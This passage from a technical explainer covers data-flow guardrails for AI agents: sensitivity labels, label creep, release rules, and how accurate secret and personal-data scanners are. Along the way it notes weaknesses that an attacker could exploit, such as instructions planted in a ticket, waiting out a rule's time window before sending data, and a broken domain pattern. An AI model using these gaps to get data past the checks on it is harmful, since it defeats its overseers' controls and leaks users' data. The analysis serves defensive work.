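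After scoring the tokens, the system still has to choose one class for each. Taking the highest-scoring class every time could produce nonsense, such as a name that begins and never ends. Privacy Filter uses a Viterbi decoder instead, a standard procedure that finds the best permitted sequence as a whole. It adds up the scores of the chosen classes and adjustments for the transitions between them:

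total score = start term + Σ class scores + Σ transition scores + end term.

Suppose the text consists only of "Dana Whitfield", and the start and end terms are zero. With invented class scores, the main options are:

| Classes for "Dana" and "Whitfield" | Class scores | Total | Total with a bonus of 0.3 for staying in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a name, background | 2.0 + 1.4 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
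| Begins a name, ends a name | 2.0 + 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Background, background | 1.5 + 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Whole name, background | 1.0 + 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Picking the highest-scoring class for each token separately would give the first row, which the decoder rules out. The decoder chooses the second row and reports the full name. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for moving from one background token to the next, the decoder chooses the third row and doesn't report the name, even though the model's scores for the individual tokens haven't changed.

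Privacy Filter has six such settings, which control how readily the decoder starts, continues and ends a span or keeps treating text as background. They serve the same purpose as a threshold. Encouraging spans improves recall but causes more false alarms, and discouraging them improves precision. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can easily try several settings on its own tickets.

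### The policy in the categories

Every recognizer depends on a decision about which data counts as personal. Presidio's email recognizer accepts any address with a valid domain and gives it a score of 1.0, so it treats the public address help@example.org the same as Dana's own. Privacy Filter's email category covers only addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person, so it should report Dana's address and ignore the help desk's.

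Privacy Filter's category for secrets also excludes sample API keys, such as the AWS documentation key that scanners have to put on an allowlist. This suits a gate on an agent's actions, because the agent may read a lot of documentation. OpenAI trained the model to ignore placeholders, but according to its model card, it sometimes reports them by mistake, along with sample credentials and public entities.

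The written definitions don't fully describe the policy either. OpenAI illustrates the model with a business email in which the model masks a product launch date and a project file number. The definition of a private date covers only dates that identify a private person, which a launch date doesn't do. The model labels the file number as an account number, so it might well label Dana's document number the same way. To learn a model's policy, a company therefore has to run the model on its own documents as well as read the list of categories.

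Presidio looks for every type of data it supports unless a program specifies which ones to find. These types include web addresses, places, and both absolute and relative dates, so a ticket with only the text "it stopped working yesterday" could count as containing personal data. Developers can choose fewer types or put particular strings, such as help@example.org, on an allowlist.

GLiNER lets the developer set much of the policy in each request, whereas changing Privacy Filter's categories requires further training. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own work. According to the model card, an internal version distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

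### Sensitive data that has no type

Recognizers look for spans of text, so they can miss sensitive information that isn't confined to one. Suppose a manager writes, "We're buying our biggest competitor, so please don't tell the sales team yet." The message contains no name, number or address, and neither Presidio nor Privacy Filter has a category for an unannounced merger, so the tool result containing it would get no sensitivity label. If the manager signed the message, a recognizer might report the signature, and the tool result would then get a label only because of the name.

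OpenAI's sample email shows the same limitation. Masking removes the exact launch date, but readers can still tell that the company is planning a launch for the second quarter.

Dana's chemotherapy is a partial exception. Presidio has types for nationality, religion and political group, but none for a medical condition, and Microsoft defines Presidio's findings as text that can directly identify an individual. Privacy Filter has no health category either, and OpenAI trained it to leave much of the surrounding context in place when that context isn't strongly linked to a person. But NVIDIA says its model also detects protected health information, so it might mark "chemotherapy" if the company using it requested a suitable type.

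These recognizers still depend on a word or phrase that the model can mark. If someone writes, "I'll be back at work once my scans are clear," a human reader would suspect a serious illness, although none of the words names one. The phrase "the only pediatrician in our village" may identify someone as surely as a name does. Finding such information requires judging what the whole passage reveals, which is why some systems add a general language model to these recognizers.

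## How does a finding become a label that controls later actions?

A recognizer scans Dana's ticket and returns a list of findings, each with a type, a position and a score. When the assistant later tries to email the contractor, the gate must allow or block the email, and the findings from the ticket don't determine which it should do. Some rule has to turn the findings into a label, define which data the label covers, and keep it in force until the assistant acts.

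### Invariant's email rule

Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* contains the rule mentioned earlier, which stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read personal data. The software raises an error if three conditions hold.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| `(out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)` | A tool returned a result, and the agent made another tool call later |
| `any(pii(out.content))` | The recognizer found at least one piece of personal data in the result |
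| `call is tool:send_email`, with the recipient pattern `^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$` | The later call sends an email, and the recipient's address doesn't end in @ourcompany.com |

In the documentation's example, a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and email them to Alice. The agent reads the notes, which contain several names, a client's email address and Alice's card number. It then looks up Alice's address, alice@gmail.com, and emails a one-sentence summary to it. The summary names the client's representative, Lily Warren, but leaves out the card number. All three conditions hold, so the software raises an error.

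The rule checks the text of the notes, the order of events, the tool's name and the recipient's address, but not the text of the email, so it would also stop a message that read only "See you at ten." In the notes for an earlier version, Invariant Labs explains that the arrow means data from the first call *can* flow into the second. The software doesn't trace whether it did. Assuming that it did is cautious, since anything a model has read may affect what it writes. Here the assumption is partly right, because Lily Warren's name did come from the notes the model had read.

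The rule in the example would stop the email even if the notes had been blank, because the contact lookup returned alice@gmail.com, which is itself personal data. According to Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, the `pii` function checks for every type it knows unless the rule specifies particular ones. Under this rule, an agent that uses a tool to look up an outsider's email address can't then write to that person. A developer could avoid this by restricting the rule to certain types, such as card numbers, or by exempting the contact tool.

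The rule also misses some leaks. It covers only personal data that arrives in a tool result, so a phone number that the user types into the chat does not trigger it. It applies only to the `send_email` tool, so the agent could still post the card number in a public comment. Invariant's companion rule for secrets does cover user messages, but it applies to public comments and code changes, not to email.

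Scanning a tool's results also can't stop a leak when the tool reads and sends data in a single step. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. Before the tool runs, their system checks the recipient against a label that the operator declared for the tool in advance. A scanner can't supply that label because the tool's result doesn't exist until the email has been sent.

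The test for outside addresses can also fail. If the email tool accepts several addresses in one string, the test treats a list that ends with a colleague's address as internal, even if the list includes outsiders. The inbox rule that Invariant Labs published alongside this one has a worse flaw, which a better detector would not fix. Its pattern, `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`, tests only the first character after the @ sign, so the rule allows mail to any domain that starts with a letter in "ourcompany.com". Mail to a gmail.com address raises an error, but mail to yahoo.com or outlook.com does not.

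Invariant's rule is simple to deploy because the software doesn't need to store a label separately. Its example code checks the list of messages before and after each round of tool calls, so a finding keeps its effect as long as the tool result stays in the list. But agents that work for a long time often replace old messages with a summary to save space. If the software receives only the summary, and the summary omits the card number, the restriction no longer applies, whereas a label recorded outside the conversation would remain.

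### From findings to a label on the whole result

Because one finding is enough, the accuracy of the label differs from the accuracy of the detector on single values. Suppose a tool result contains k sensitive values and the detector finds each one independently with recall r. It misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so the result gets a label with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If a detector has 60% recall, a ticket with five sensitive values gets a label 99% of the time, while a ticket whose only sensitive content is one API key gets one 60% of the time.

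False alarms add up in the same way. If a harmless result contains n strings that the detector could mistake for sensitive data, and the detector flags each with probability f, the result gets a false label with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per string, 18% of harmless results with 200 such strings get a false label, and 63% of those with 1,000 do. To keep false labels below 1% for results with 200 strings, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless string in 20,000.

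One remedy is to require at least two findings. In Invariant's language, a developer would only have to compare the length of the list with 1 instead of 0. The probabilities below again assume independent errors.

| Tool result | Label if there is any finding | Label if there are at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Five sensitive values, each found with probability 60% | 99% | 91% |
| One API key, found with probability 60% | 60% | 0% |
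| 200 harmless strings, each flagged with probability 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% |

Requiring two findings removes about nine-tenths of the false labels, but a lone key then never gets a label. A company could require only one finding for secrets and two for personal data, but a message that contains a single patient's name would still go unlabeled.

These calculations overstate recall, because a detector's misses tend to occur together. The phone numbers in a table usually have the same format and column heading, so a recognizer that misses one will probably miss the rest. If it doesn't support the format, even a table with 5,000 rows gets no label.

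Privacy Filter's recall on phone numbers, 92% with introductory words and 32% without, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each of a company's tool results contains five phone numbers, and only half of the results have introductory words before the numbers. Average recall is then 62%, so the formula predicts that 0.8% of results go unlabeled. But Privacy Filter would miss all five numbers in about 15% of the results without introductory words (0.68⁵) and in almost none of the others, so about 7% of all results would go unlabeled, nine times the prediction.

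False alarms occur together too. If a recognizer mistakes one order number in a column for a phone number, it may well report the whole column. For a given false-alarm rate per string, this clustering means that fewer clean results get labeled, but each mislabeled result has dozens of findings, so requiring two findings before applying the label doesn't help.

A result can also get the right label for the wrong reason. If a scanner misses the API key in a ticket but a recognizer detects the customer's name, a single yes-or-no label still stops the email.

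### What the label records

A finding about a name can make up for a missed key only when the same label covers both. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling groups of agents, uses separate labels: one for reading sensitive data, one for access to credentials, four for dangerous kinds of action, and one for attempts to override the agent's instructions. With separate labels, a company could let its assistant give a courier a customer's address but forbid all outside messages once the assistant has read a password. A missed key then matters more, because finding a name would not trigger that ban.

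Separate labels also take more work to set up. To add a new kind of data in *SafeFlow*, the operator has to specify before deployment which evidence supports the label, how far it spreads, and which rule blocks or releases the data.

The detector may not supply every type that a rule could use. Invariant's secret detector returns four types, covering GitHub, AWS, Azure and Slack credentials. The password Bluebird7 belongs to none of them, so it can't trigger a rule built on this detector, however the rule's author defines the labels.

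A label can also name the people who may read the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in an agent called Prudentia. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both. These labels could solve the problem of the customer who counts as an outsider. Dana's ticket would list Dana and the support team as readers, so the assistant could confirm the phone number to Dana but not to the contractor.

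A detector can't produce that list, but the ticket system could, because it records who wrote the ticket. If the company has only the finding, it has to use a default for each type of data, such as "employees only" for phone numbers, which again treats Dana as an outsider.

Some systems keep the detector's uncertainty in the label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a record of the event that produced the data. A gate could then hold an email for approval at a score of 0.5 and block it at 0.9. More often, software uses the score once and then discards it. In UiPath's automation software, the developer chooses which types of data to detect and sets a threshold for each, and the software doesn't act on findings that score below it (*Out-of-the-box guardrails*, UiPath documentation).

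### What the label covers

The narrowest label applies to a single value, such as one phone number. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that works this way. Its agent first writes a plan, much like a short program, and the system checks each step of the plan against the labels. The label for a step s with inputs x₁ to xₙ is

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

The symbol ⊔ combines labels so that the result is at least as strict as each of them. The term pc is the label of the conditions under which the step runs, and it covers leaks that involve no copying. Suppose the plan sends the contractor one of two standard messages, depending on whether the ticket mentions an illness. Neither message contains text from the ticket, but a contractor who knows both messages can tell whether the ticket mentions an illness. The term pc therefore gives the email the ticket's label. *SPA* treats loops the same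 way, since an agent that sends one email per customer reveals how many customers there are.

Labels on values are useful only if the model that chooses the next action doesn't read the values. Prudentia builds on an earlier system that stores tool results from untrusted sources in variables. The main model can pass a variable to a tool, or to a second model that can't call any tools, without seeing what it contains. If the main model opens a variable without the user's endorsement, the content's label applies to the main model's whole context from then on. Prudentia then opens all the other variables, because keeping them closed no longer has any benefit.

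Such an assistant could forward a public help page to the contractor while Dana's ticket stayed in a closed variable. But some model has to read the ticket to find out what was wrong with the export. If the second model reads it and writes a summary, the summary inherits the ticket's label.

Most agents don't separate their data like this, so their labels cover whole tool results or the whole session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model processes its context as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream determines which parts should share a label. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labeling web text by the site it came from. A session label records only that something sensitive came in at some point, while a label on each result lets the gate at least report that Dana's ticket caused the block, which helps whoever decides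 on an exception.

### Label creep

A label on one tool result usually spreads, because the agent uses the result to produce other things. If the assistant summarizes Dana's ticket, the summary might contain the phone number, hint at the illness, or contain nothing personal. Software outside the model can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the summary. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

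This leads to label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the spread of a sensitive label to the output of every operation that the labeled information contributes to. In practice, the label spreads further, because software that can't measure whether the information contributed to an output has to label the output as if it did.

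Suppose the assistant reads Dana's ticket in the morning and then writes a note for the engineers about the export button. The note gets the ticket's label. A second agent reads the note while it updates a public help page, so its draft gets the label too, and the gate stops it from publishing the page, even if the page contains only the words "Exports now work in all browsers." In a group of agents, a coordinator can pick up the label just by passing the note along, and *SPA* keeps labels from one user request to the next, so they may remain after a task ends. If every piece of data ends up with every label, the labels no longer show which data is sensitive.

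Label creep spreads false labels as well as correct ones. If the only finding in a ticket was an order number that passed the Luhn test, the note, the draft and the help page inherit the same label as if it had been a real card number. Over a long session, such false labels accumulate.

### Removing a label

Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents that had no way to remove labels. They found that arranging the agents better reduced the spread of labels but couldn't prevent it. Most designs therefore allow some exception, and they differ mainly in who may grant it and how much it covers.

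The agent's own model shouldn't be able to clear a label, because an attacker who can plant instructions in a ticket can also plant a reason why the ticket is harmless. In *SafeFlow*, a label stays until the data meets an explicit release rule, and a model's explanation can't clear it. Kravchenko and colleagues also treat the model as untrusted. In their system, the session label can only become stricter, but an authority such as a human reviewer, a fixed rule or a separate model can approve one exact call. If the agent then changes the recipient or the text, the approval no longer applies, and the next email needs a new one.

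Approving each call is safer than removing the label, but it takes more of people's time. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email from an untrusted source that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can carry out all ten, whereas otherwise it has to ask ten times. They deliberately left out the equivalent shortcut for confidential data, known as declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A reviewer who approves one email can see what will be sent and to whom, but declassifying a whole ticket allows disclosure to recipients nobody has thought of yet.

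That argument is convincing for correct labels. To reject a false one, the reviewer only has to see that 4000002026110781 is an order number, which stays true whoever receives the email. A system could therefore let a reviewer permanently delete a mistaken finding while still requiring approval for each disclosure of real data. To do this, it has to keep the findings behind the label as well as the label.

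Kravchenko and colleagues also let the agent read restricted data in a temporary branch of the session. The branch takes on the data's label, returns only a tightly limited answer to the main session, such as one choice from a fixed list, and then ends. The assistant could use a branch to find out whether Dana's problem concerns exports, logins or billing without changing the main session's label. The limit also restricts what an attacker can pass to the main session, though a manipulated branch could still return the wrong choice.

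A label can also expire. An open-source tool from Interactive Inc. has an example rule that warns when an agent reads a database and then posts to Slack, with a "window" of 10 that limits how far back the rule applies. Expiry reduces false alarms about old, irrelevant reads, but the sensitive text may still be in the model's context after the label expires. An attacker could also plant instructions for the agent to take harmless steps until the window has passed and then send the data.

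### Redacting, blocking or passing on

A system can respond to a finding in several ways, including passing the result on with a label. UiPath's guardrail can scan a tool's inputs and outputs, and the developer decides whether a finding leads to a log entry, a block or a request to a person. If the company blocks every ticket with personal data, the assistant never sees Dana's phone number and the gate needs no label, but the assistant can't work on the ticket.

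Redaction is less drastic, since it removes only the findings. UiPath's *PII masking* describes a reversible form. The software changes "Call John Doe at 123-456-7890" to "Call person_1 at phone_1" before the text reaches the language model, then puts the original values back into the model's answer. This protects the data from the company that runs the model, but not necessarily from the contractor, who would presumably receive the real number if the assistant wrote "phone_1" in an email. A gate that inspected the email before the software restored the values could treat the placeholder as a label on that one value, but it would still miss Dana's chemotherapy, which has no placeholder.

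Kravchenko and colleagues allow software to remove a ticket's label after redaction if the operator has registered the redaction program and specified which labels it may change. But redaction needs much higher recall than labeling does. A detector with 60% recall finds at least one of five sensitive values 99% of the time, which is enough to set a label. It finds all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and on average it leaves two in the text. If the software then removes the label, the remaining values can be sent to anyone.

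A summary raises the same problem. DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* (2026), from a Columbia University research group, notes that DLP checks can catch some sensitive values in a final output but can't establish how a summary or total was produced. A scan that finds nothing in the assistant's summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary is harmless.

A false alarm usually does less harm with redaction than with a label. If a recognizer mistakes Dana's order number for a card number, redaction removes that number and the assistant may have to ask for it again. With a label, the same mistake can stop every later email to an outsider.

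### Results that nobody fully scanned

All of this assumes that the detector read the whole tool result. It may have run out of time, stopped at a size limit, or received a screenshot when it can read only text. Invariant's language has a separate function for extracting text from images. The published email rule doesn't call that function, so it wouldn't find a card number in a picture.

Partial scans are harder to notice. UiPath lists the languages in which its masking can detect each type of data, and it lists Polish for people's names but not for phone numbers. If Dana wrote in Polish, the software might mask the name and leave the phone number, and the result would not show that the check for phone numbers was missing.

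A system that lets such results through without a label fails open, and one that stops the agent fails closed. UiPath does both. According to its guardrail documentation, dated December 2025, if a customer's entitlement to a guardrail lapses, agents skip it and their runs don't fail. UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) still listed the personal-data guardrail in May 2026. If a customer turns on the masking feature without an entitlement, however, the agents fail. UiPath says this is intentional, because customers might otherwise assume that masking was active while sensitive data went to the model. The same reasoning applies to a skipped guardrail, because the rule still appears in the developer's settings but has no effect.

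Masking is also limited to 200 model requests containing personal data per minute. Above that, the software returns an error. A busy support team would notice the error at once, but a gate that treated the overload as "no findings" would keep working and let everything through.

If a system fails closed, a slow scanner could stop all work, including tasks that send nothing to anyone. Kravchenko and colleagues avoid this with a third value, Unknown, for results from tools that nobody has labeled yet. They don't rank it between trusted and suspicious, because any fixed position would be a guess. The agent can keep working with the data, and the system tries to replace Unknown only when a check depends on it. If it can't, the check fails and the system reports that the label was never established.

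The same approach would suit a scan that timed out. The assistant could read the ticket, search the documentation and write an internal note right away. If it then tried to email the contractor, the system would scan the ticket again with more time, or ask a person. The label can also be "unknown" when a scan covered only part of a file. If the label is yes-or-no, one finding in the first half is enough to mark the whole file as sensitive, but if the scan finds nothing in the first half, the label stays "unknown".

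Kravchenko and colleagues prove that delaying the decision is safe if the late check never returns a label that is too lenient. A detector violates this condition whenever it misses sensitive data. If the second scan finds 60% of lone API keys, it changes the label on the other 40% from unknown to clean, and the gate then allows an email containing one of them to be sent.

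## How accurate are secret scanners?

The 60% recall in these examples is illustrative. When Basak and colleagues tested nine real scanners in 2023, recall ranged from 17% to 88%. The benchmark, *SecretBench*, contains 97,479 candidate secrets, which two researchers had checked by hand. They judged 15,084 to be real, but only 4,457 of those are distinct, because many are copies of the same secret in different files or older versions of the code.

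### The 2023 comparison

The results apply to the versions of that time, such as Gitleaks 8.2.7 and TruffleHog 3.18.0. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts. (The paper's text at one point gives GitHub's recall as 6%, but its table gives 36%.)

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Distinct secrets found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 1,606 | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 3,901 | 88% |
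| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 2,151 | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 2,068 | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 2,323 | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 956 | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 751 | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 1,707 | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 2,979 | 67% |

No scanner had both high precision and high recall. Three-quarters of the GitHub scanner's alerts were correct, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the secrets. Gitleaks found most of the secrets, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. SpectralOps had the second-highest recall, but only one in 324 of its alerts was correct. SpectralOps and Commercial X both use machine learning, which evidently didn't guarantee high precision.

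A scanner's overall recall also hides large differences between types of secret:

| Type of secret | Distinct secrets | GitHub | Gitleaks | TruffleHog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 2,800 | 33% | 99% | 59% |
| API keys | 641 | 38% | 75% | 33% |
| Authentication keys and tokens | 537 | 48% | 56% | 57% |
| Generic secrets | 132 | 42% | 94% | 14% |
| Database and server addresses | 66 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
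| Passwords | 60 | 23% | 85% | 17% |
| Other, including usernames | 221 | 36% | 74% | 29% |

Private keys make up 63% of the distinct secrets, so they largely determine overall recall. They are easy to find because each begins with a standard header line. Without them, Gitleaks's recall drops from 88% to 69%, while GitHub's is 42% and TruffleHog's is 41%. A support assistant probably reads far more passwords than private keys, but the benchmark contains only 60 distinct passwords, so Gitleaks's 85% recall on passwords is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

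The scanners partly complement each other. TruffleHog found nearly all the database and server addresses that contain credentials, while Gitleaks missed more than half of them. A company could run both but would get both sets of false alarms. If their alerts never overlapped, the combined precision would be about 19%.

### Causes of the errors

Basak and colleagues examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each scanner. They attribute the false alarms to weak filters, as well as to the generic patterns and misleading entropy scores described earlier. For example, Repo-supervisor's filter for fragments of web-page code discards `button[value='submit']` but lets through `shape=rect;rounded=1`, which the scanner then reports as a secret.

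The scanners missed secrets because of faulty patterns, skipped file types and missing rules. For example, ggshield skips HTML files, which contain 1,337 of the 15,084 labeled secrets (9%).

The paper doesn't count how often each cause occurred, so it can't show which repair would help most. Live verification is the only remedy it measures, and the high precision came with lower recall. Even if all of TruffleHog's correct verified findings were distinct, they would be only 12% of the distinct secrets in the benchmark. Some of these omissions are probably not errors, since owners may have revoked many of the other secrets.

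### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark contains only secrets that existing tools could find. Its makers chose the repositories using 761 patterns, 751 of them from TruffleHog's code. They then ran TruffleHog and Gitleaks on those repositories and labeled only what at least one of them flagged. If a developer wrote "you can log in as me with Bluebird7" in a comment and neither scanner flagged it, the benchmark doesn't include that password, and missing it doesn't lower any scanner's measured recall. True recall may therefore be lower than the table shows for all nine scanners, and the comparison favors TruffleHog and Gitleaks.

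The same choice has the opposite effect on precision, making it look lower. If GitHub's scanner reported a real secret that TruffleHog and Gitleaks had both missed, Basak and colleagues counted the report as a false alarm, so GitHub's true precision could be higher than 75%.

Precision is also measured per alert, and recall per distinct secret. Gitleaks raised 21,047 correct alerts for 3,901 distinct secrets, about five for each. A key that appears in 100 old versions of a file can count as 100 correct alerts when precision is calculated. For recall, it counts once, and the scanner only has to find it somewhere in the repository. Under a stricter count, which requires the right version, file and line for every copy, recall is 86% for Gitleaks, 31% for TruffleHog and 3% for GitHub.

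Neither count quite measures how well a scanner would label a single file that an agent opens. In the lenient count, a key counts as found even if the scanner found it in some other file. A scanner that reports each secret only once scores lower in the strict count, although one report would be enough for a label.

Scanners print the same secret in different ways, so Basak and colleagues matched findings to the benchmark by textual similarity. They checked 100 findings per scanner, and the matching was right 97% of the time. But it counted 1,606 distinct secrets as found by GitHub's scanner from only 1,292 correct alerts, which suggests that some alerts matched several secrets. This could easily happen with private keys, because one of the two similarity measures counts a score of 0.7 or higher as a match, and two long strings with the same characters in a completely different order can score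 0.83. GitHub's true recall may therefore be below 36%.

The labels reflect which secrets looked real to two readers, who agreed closely but did not test any of them. *SecretBench* also reports an email survey of developers about 200 of the labels. Of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed, 6 disagreed and 6 were unsure. Some labels depend on how a secret is defined. Rahman and Wahab point out that the collection labels certain public keys as sensitive, although their owners may publish them deliberately.

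The benchmark's secrets all come from code repositories. Agents also encounter credentials in written instructions and printed output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* describes these as channels that existing detectors don't cover.

### Counting tokens, spans and files

The model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter reports results on a second collection, CredData. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) describes CredData as covering eight kinds of credential in about 20 programming languages and file formats. According to *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), the credentials are synthetic versions of ones found in real repositories.

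The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* scores the filter by token and by span:

| Measure on CredData | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision, by token | 75% |
| Recall, by token | 97% |
| F1, by token | 84% |
| F1, by exact span | 62% |

A quarter of the tokens the filter marked were harmless. OpenAI checked whether some of these were real secrets that lacked labels, but correcting the labels raised precision by only 0.3 percentage points.

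The span score is lower partly because it requires a finding to start and end exactly where the labeled secret does. Suppose a log contains the address `postgres://dana:Bluebird7@db.example.com/tickets`, and the benchmark labels only the password, `Bluebird7`. If the filter marks the whole address or only `Blue`, exact matching counts one false alarm and one miss.

When redacting, marking the whole address removes the server's name, which the assistant may need to diagnose the fault, while marking only "Blue" leaves "bird7" in the text and makes the password easier to guess. Neither error affects a yes-or-no label, because any finding that overlaps the password is enough to label the log correctly. The span score therefore probably understates how well the filter labels logs.

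The token score can have the opposite effect, because it gives long secrets more weight. Suppose a collection contains ten private keys of 1,000 tokens each and 75 passwords of four tokens each. A filter that finds all the keys and none of the passwords has a token recall of 97% but misses 75 of the 85 secrets. Neither score measures how many files would get the right label.

OpenAI's tests on short invented texts suggest that the filter does have this weakness. Its recall for secrets was 71% when a clue such as "my password is" came before the secret, 42% when the clue came after it, and 36% when there was no clue. These figures are much lower than the 97% on CredData, but the texts and the counting method were also different.

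Tyagi and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, compared several detectors on three subsets of CredData. Privacy Filter and Samsung's scanner CredSweeper had higher character-level F1 scores than Gitleaks and detect-secrets, another pattern-based scanner. The study mainly tested a different method, which marks text that is unlikely according to a language model. Given one character from a secret and one from harmless code, this method rated the secret one as more unlikely about 90% of the time. But its F1 was only 0.47, because the code contained so many harmless characters that any single threshold marked too many of them.

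### Later tests of pattern scanners

Tests from 2026 show that the old causes of misses remain, but they use different collections, so they can't directly measure how much scanners have improved since 2023. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tests Gitleaks 8.21.2, TruffleHog 3.82.13 and a scanner Mishra wrote by generating keys in a known format and changing only the text around them.

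Gitleaks detected nine of the ten types of key when they appeared between quotation marks, the usual position. It missed six of those nine when the key was a bare value in a function call, as in `f(AKIA...)`. The rules for these six types include a short list of characters that may follow a key, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. The list omits closing parentheses, commas and full stops. The rules would therefore also miss the key if a customer wrote "our key is AKIA..., but it stopped working", or ended a sentence with the key and a full stop.

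Mishra's own scanner had a rarer fault. It missed keys for the email service SendGrid when they ended in a hyphen, as about one in 64 do. Its rule required a word boundary after the key, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't form one. Mishra's first repair fixed this but made the rule miss keys followed by a hyphen, a fault that only a further test revealed.

The surrounding punctuation did not affect TruffleHog, but it detected only six of the ten key types when each key appeared alone. It reported an AWS key ID only if the matching secret key was in the same file. This is reasonable because the ID grants no access by itself, but a test that scores each key separately counts the unreported ID as a miss.

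TruffleHog's recall on 400 generated secrets was 60%. Gitleaks' was 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the tokens of one type were. Each scanner found either all 40 examples of a type or none of them, so the 400 secrets amount to only ten observations. The differences between scanners were not statistically significant.

The false-alarm results depended just as much on the test material. Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised no false alarms on 700 harmless lines that Mishra assembled. In three widely used Python projects, however, Gitleaks reported 12 strings and TruffleHog 27. Mishra counts all of these as false alarms, assuming that published code contains no working secrets.

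*Secrets That Survive Everything* tested nine scanners on its 194 credentials from web applications and found that missing rules can greatly lower recall. On a subset of 129, TruffleHog found 7% with its default rules and 50% after the study added six rules for the most common types. On the full set, with the added rules, TruffleHog had 90% precision and 37% recall. Another scanner, SecretFinder, had 32% recall with the same additions but only 4% precision, because it mistook many identifiers in the compressed code for keys.

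SecretSifter had the highest recall of the nine, at 78%, but the paper's author developed that scanner. All the credentials came from one organization that relied heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Of the 194 credentials, 91 belonged to two types that TruffleHog missed entirely, although the added rules were meant to cover both. This could indicate a problem with the rules or the matching. TruffleHog's recall on the other 103 credentials was 69%.

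### Tests of language models

Language models improve precision more clearly than recall. Rahman and Wahab's best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless candidates and missed 37 of 1,500 real secrets. But half of the test candidates were real secrets, compared with 15% in *SecretBench* as a whole, and a higher share of real secrets inflates precision. GPT-4o, given a few examples in its prompt, had 93% precision on the same test. At the same error rates, its precision on the full *SecretBench* mix would be about 72%, while the fine-tuned model's would stay above 98%.

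Duplicated data is another reason to doubt such scores. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, compared the 200 characters before and after each candidate in *SecretBench* and found that 69% of candidates had exactly the same surroundings as another. If a random split puts one copy in the training set and another in the test set, a model can score well by remembering the training copy. Rahman and Wahab drew both sets at random from *SecretBench*, so duplicates may have raised their scores.

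To measure the effect, Soltaniani and Ghafari trained several models on part of the collection and compared a test on the original mix with one on unique examples only:

| Model | Recall on the original mix | Recall on unique examples | Precision on the original mix | Precision on unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code | 98% | 92% | 97% | 91% |
| Random forest, a simpler method | 86% | 56% | 96% | 85% |

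The unique examples may also be harder for other reasons, but the random forest evidently relied heavily on repeated examples. GraphCodeBERT kept most of its accuracy, so the advantage of language models is probably real, though smaller than in the original scores.

Biringa and Kul report an F1 score 13% above the previous best on CredData. But as they describe it, their classifier sorts credentials into eight kinds and has no category for harmless text, so its score is little help in estimating how many false alarms a scanner would raise.

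If Gitleaks finds 88% of secrets and a language model that filters its findings keeps 97.5% of those, the combined recall is about 86%. A company would accept that small loss in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Finding more secrets requires a model that reads the whole text.

Language models that look for secrets in code have so far also raised many false alarms. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran three models over 224 code files to look for security faults, including secrets. The models often flagged code that loads a secret from a separate file, which is the recommended alternative to writing it into the program. They also mistook constants such as `calendar.MONDAY` for secrets. Each file took about 30 to 90 seconds on a local server, which is too slow for checking every tool result before an agent continues.

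## How accurate are personal-data recognizers?

Published scores for personal-data recognizers range from under 5% to over 95%, sometimes for the same model. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports that the filter has a token F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six languages, but only 54.5% on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training texts, its score on SPY rose to 96%.

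### Whose details count

Most of the filter's errors on SPY were false alarms, and a little training removed nearly all of them:

| Share of SPY's training texts used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 80% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| 10% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
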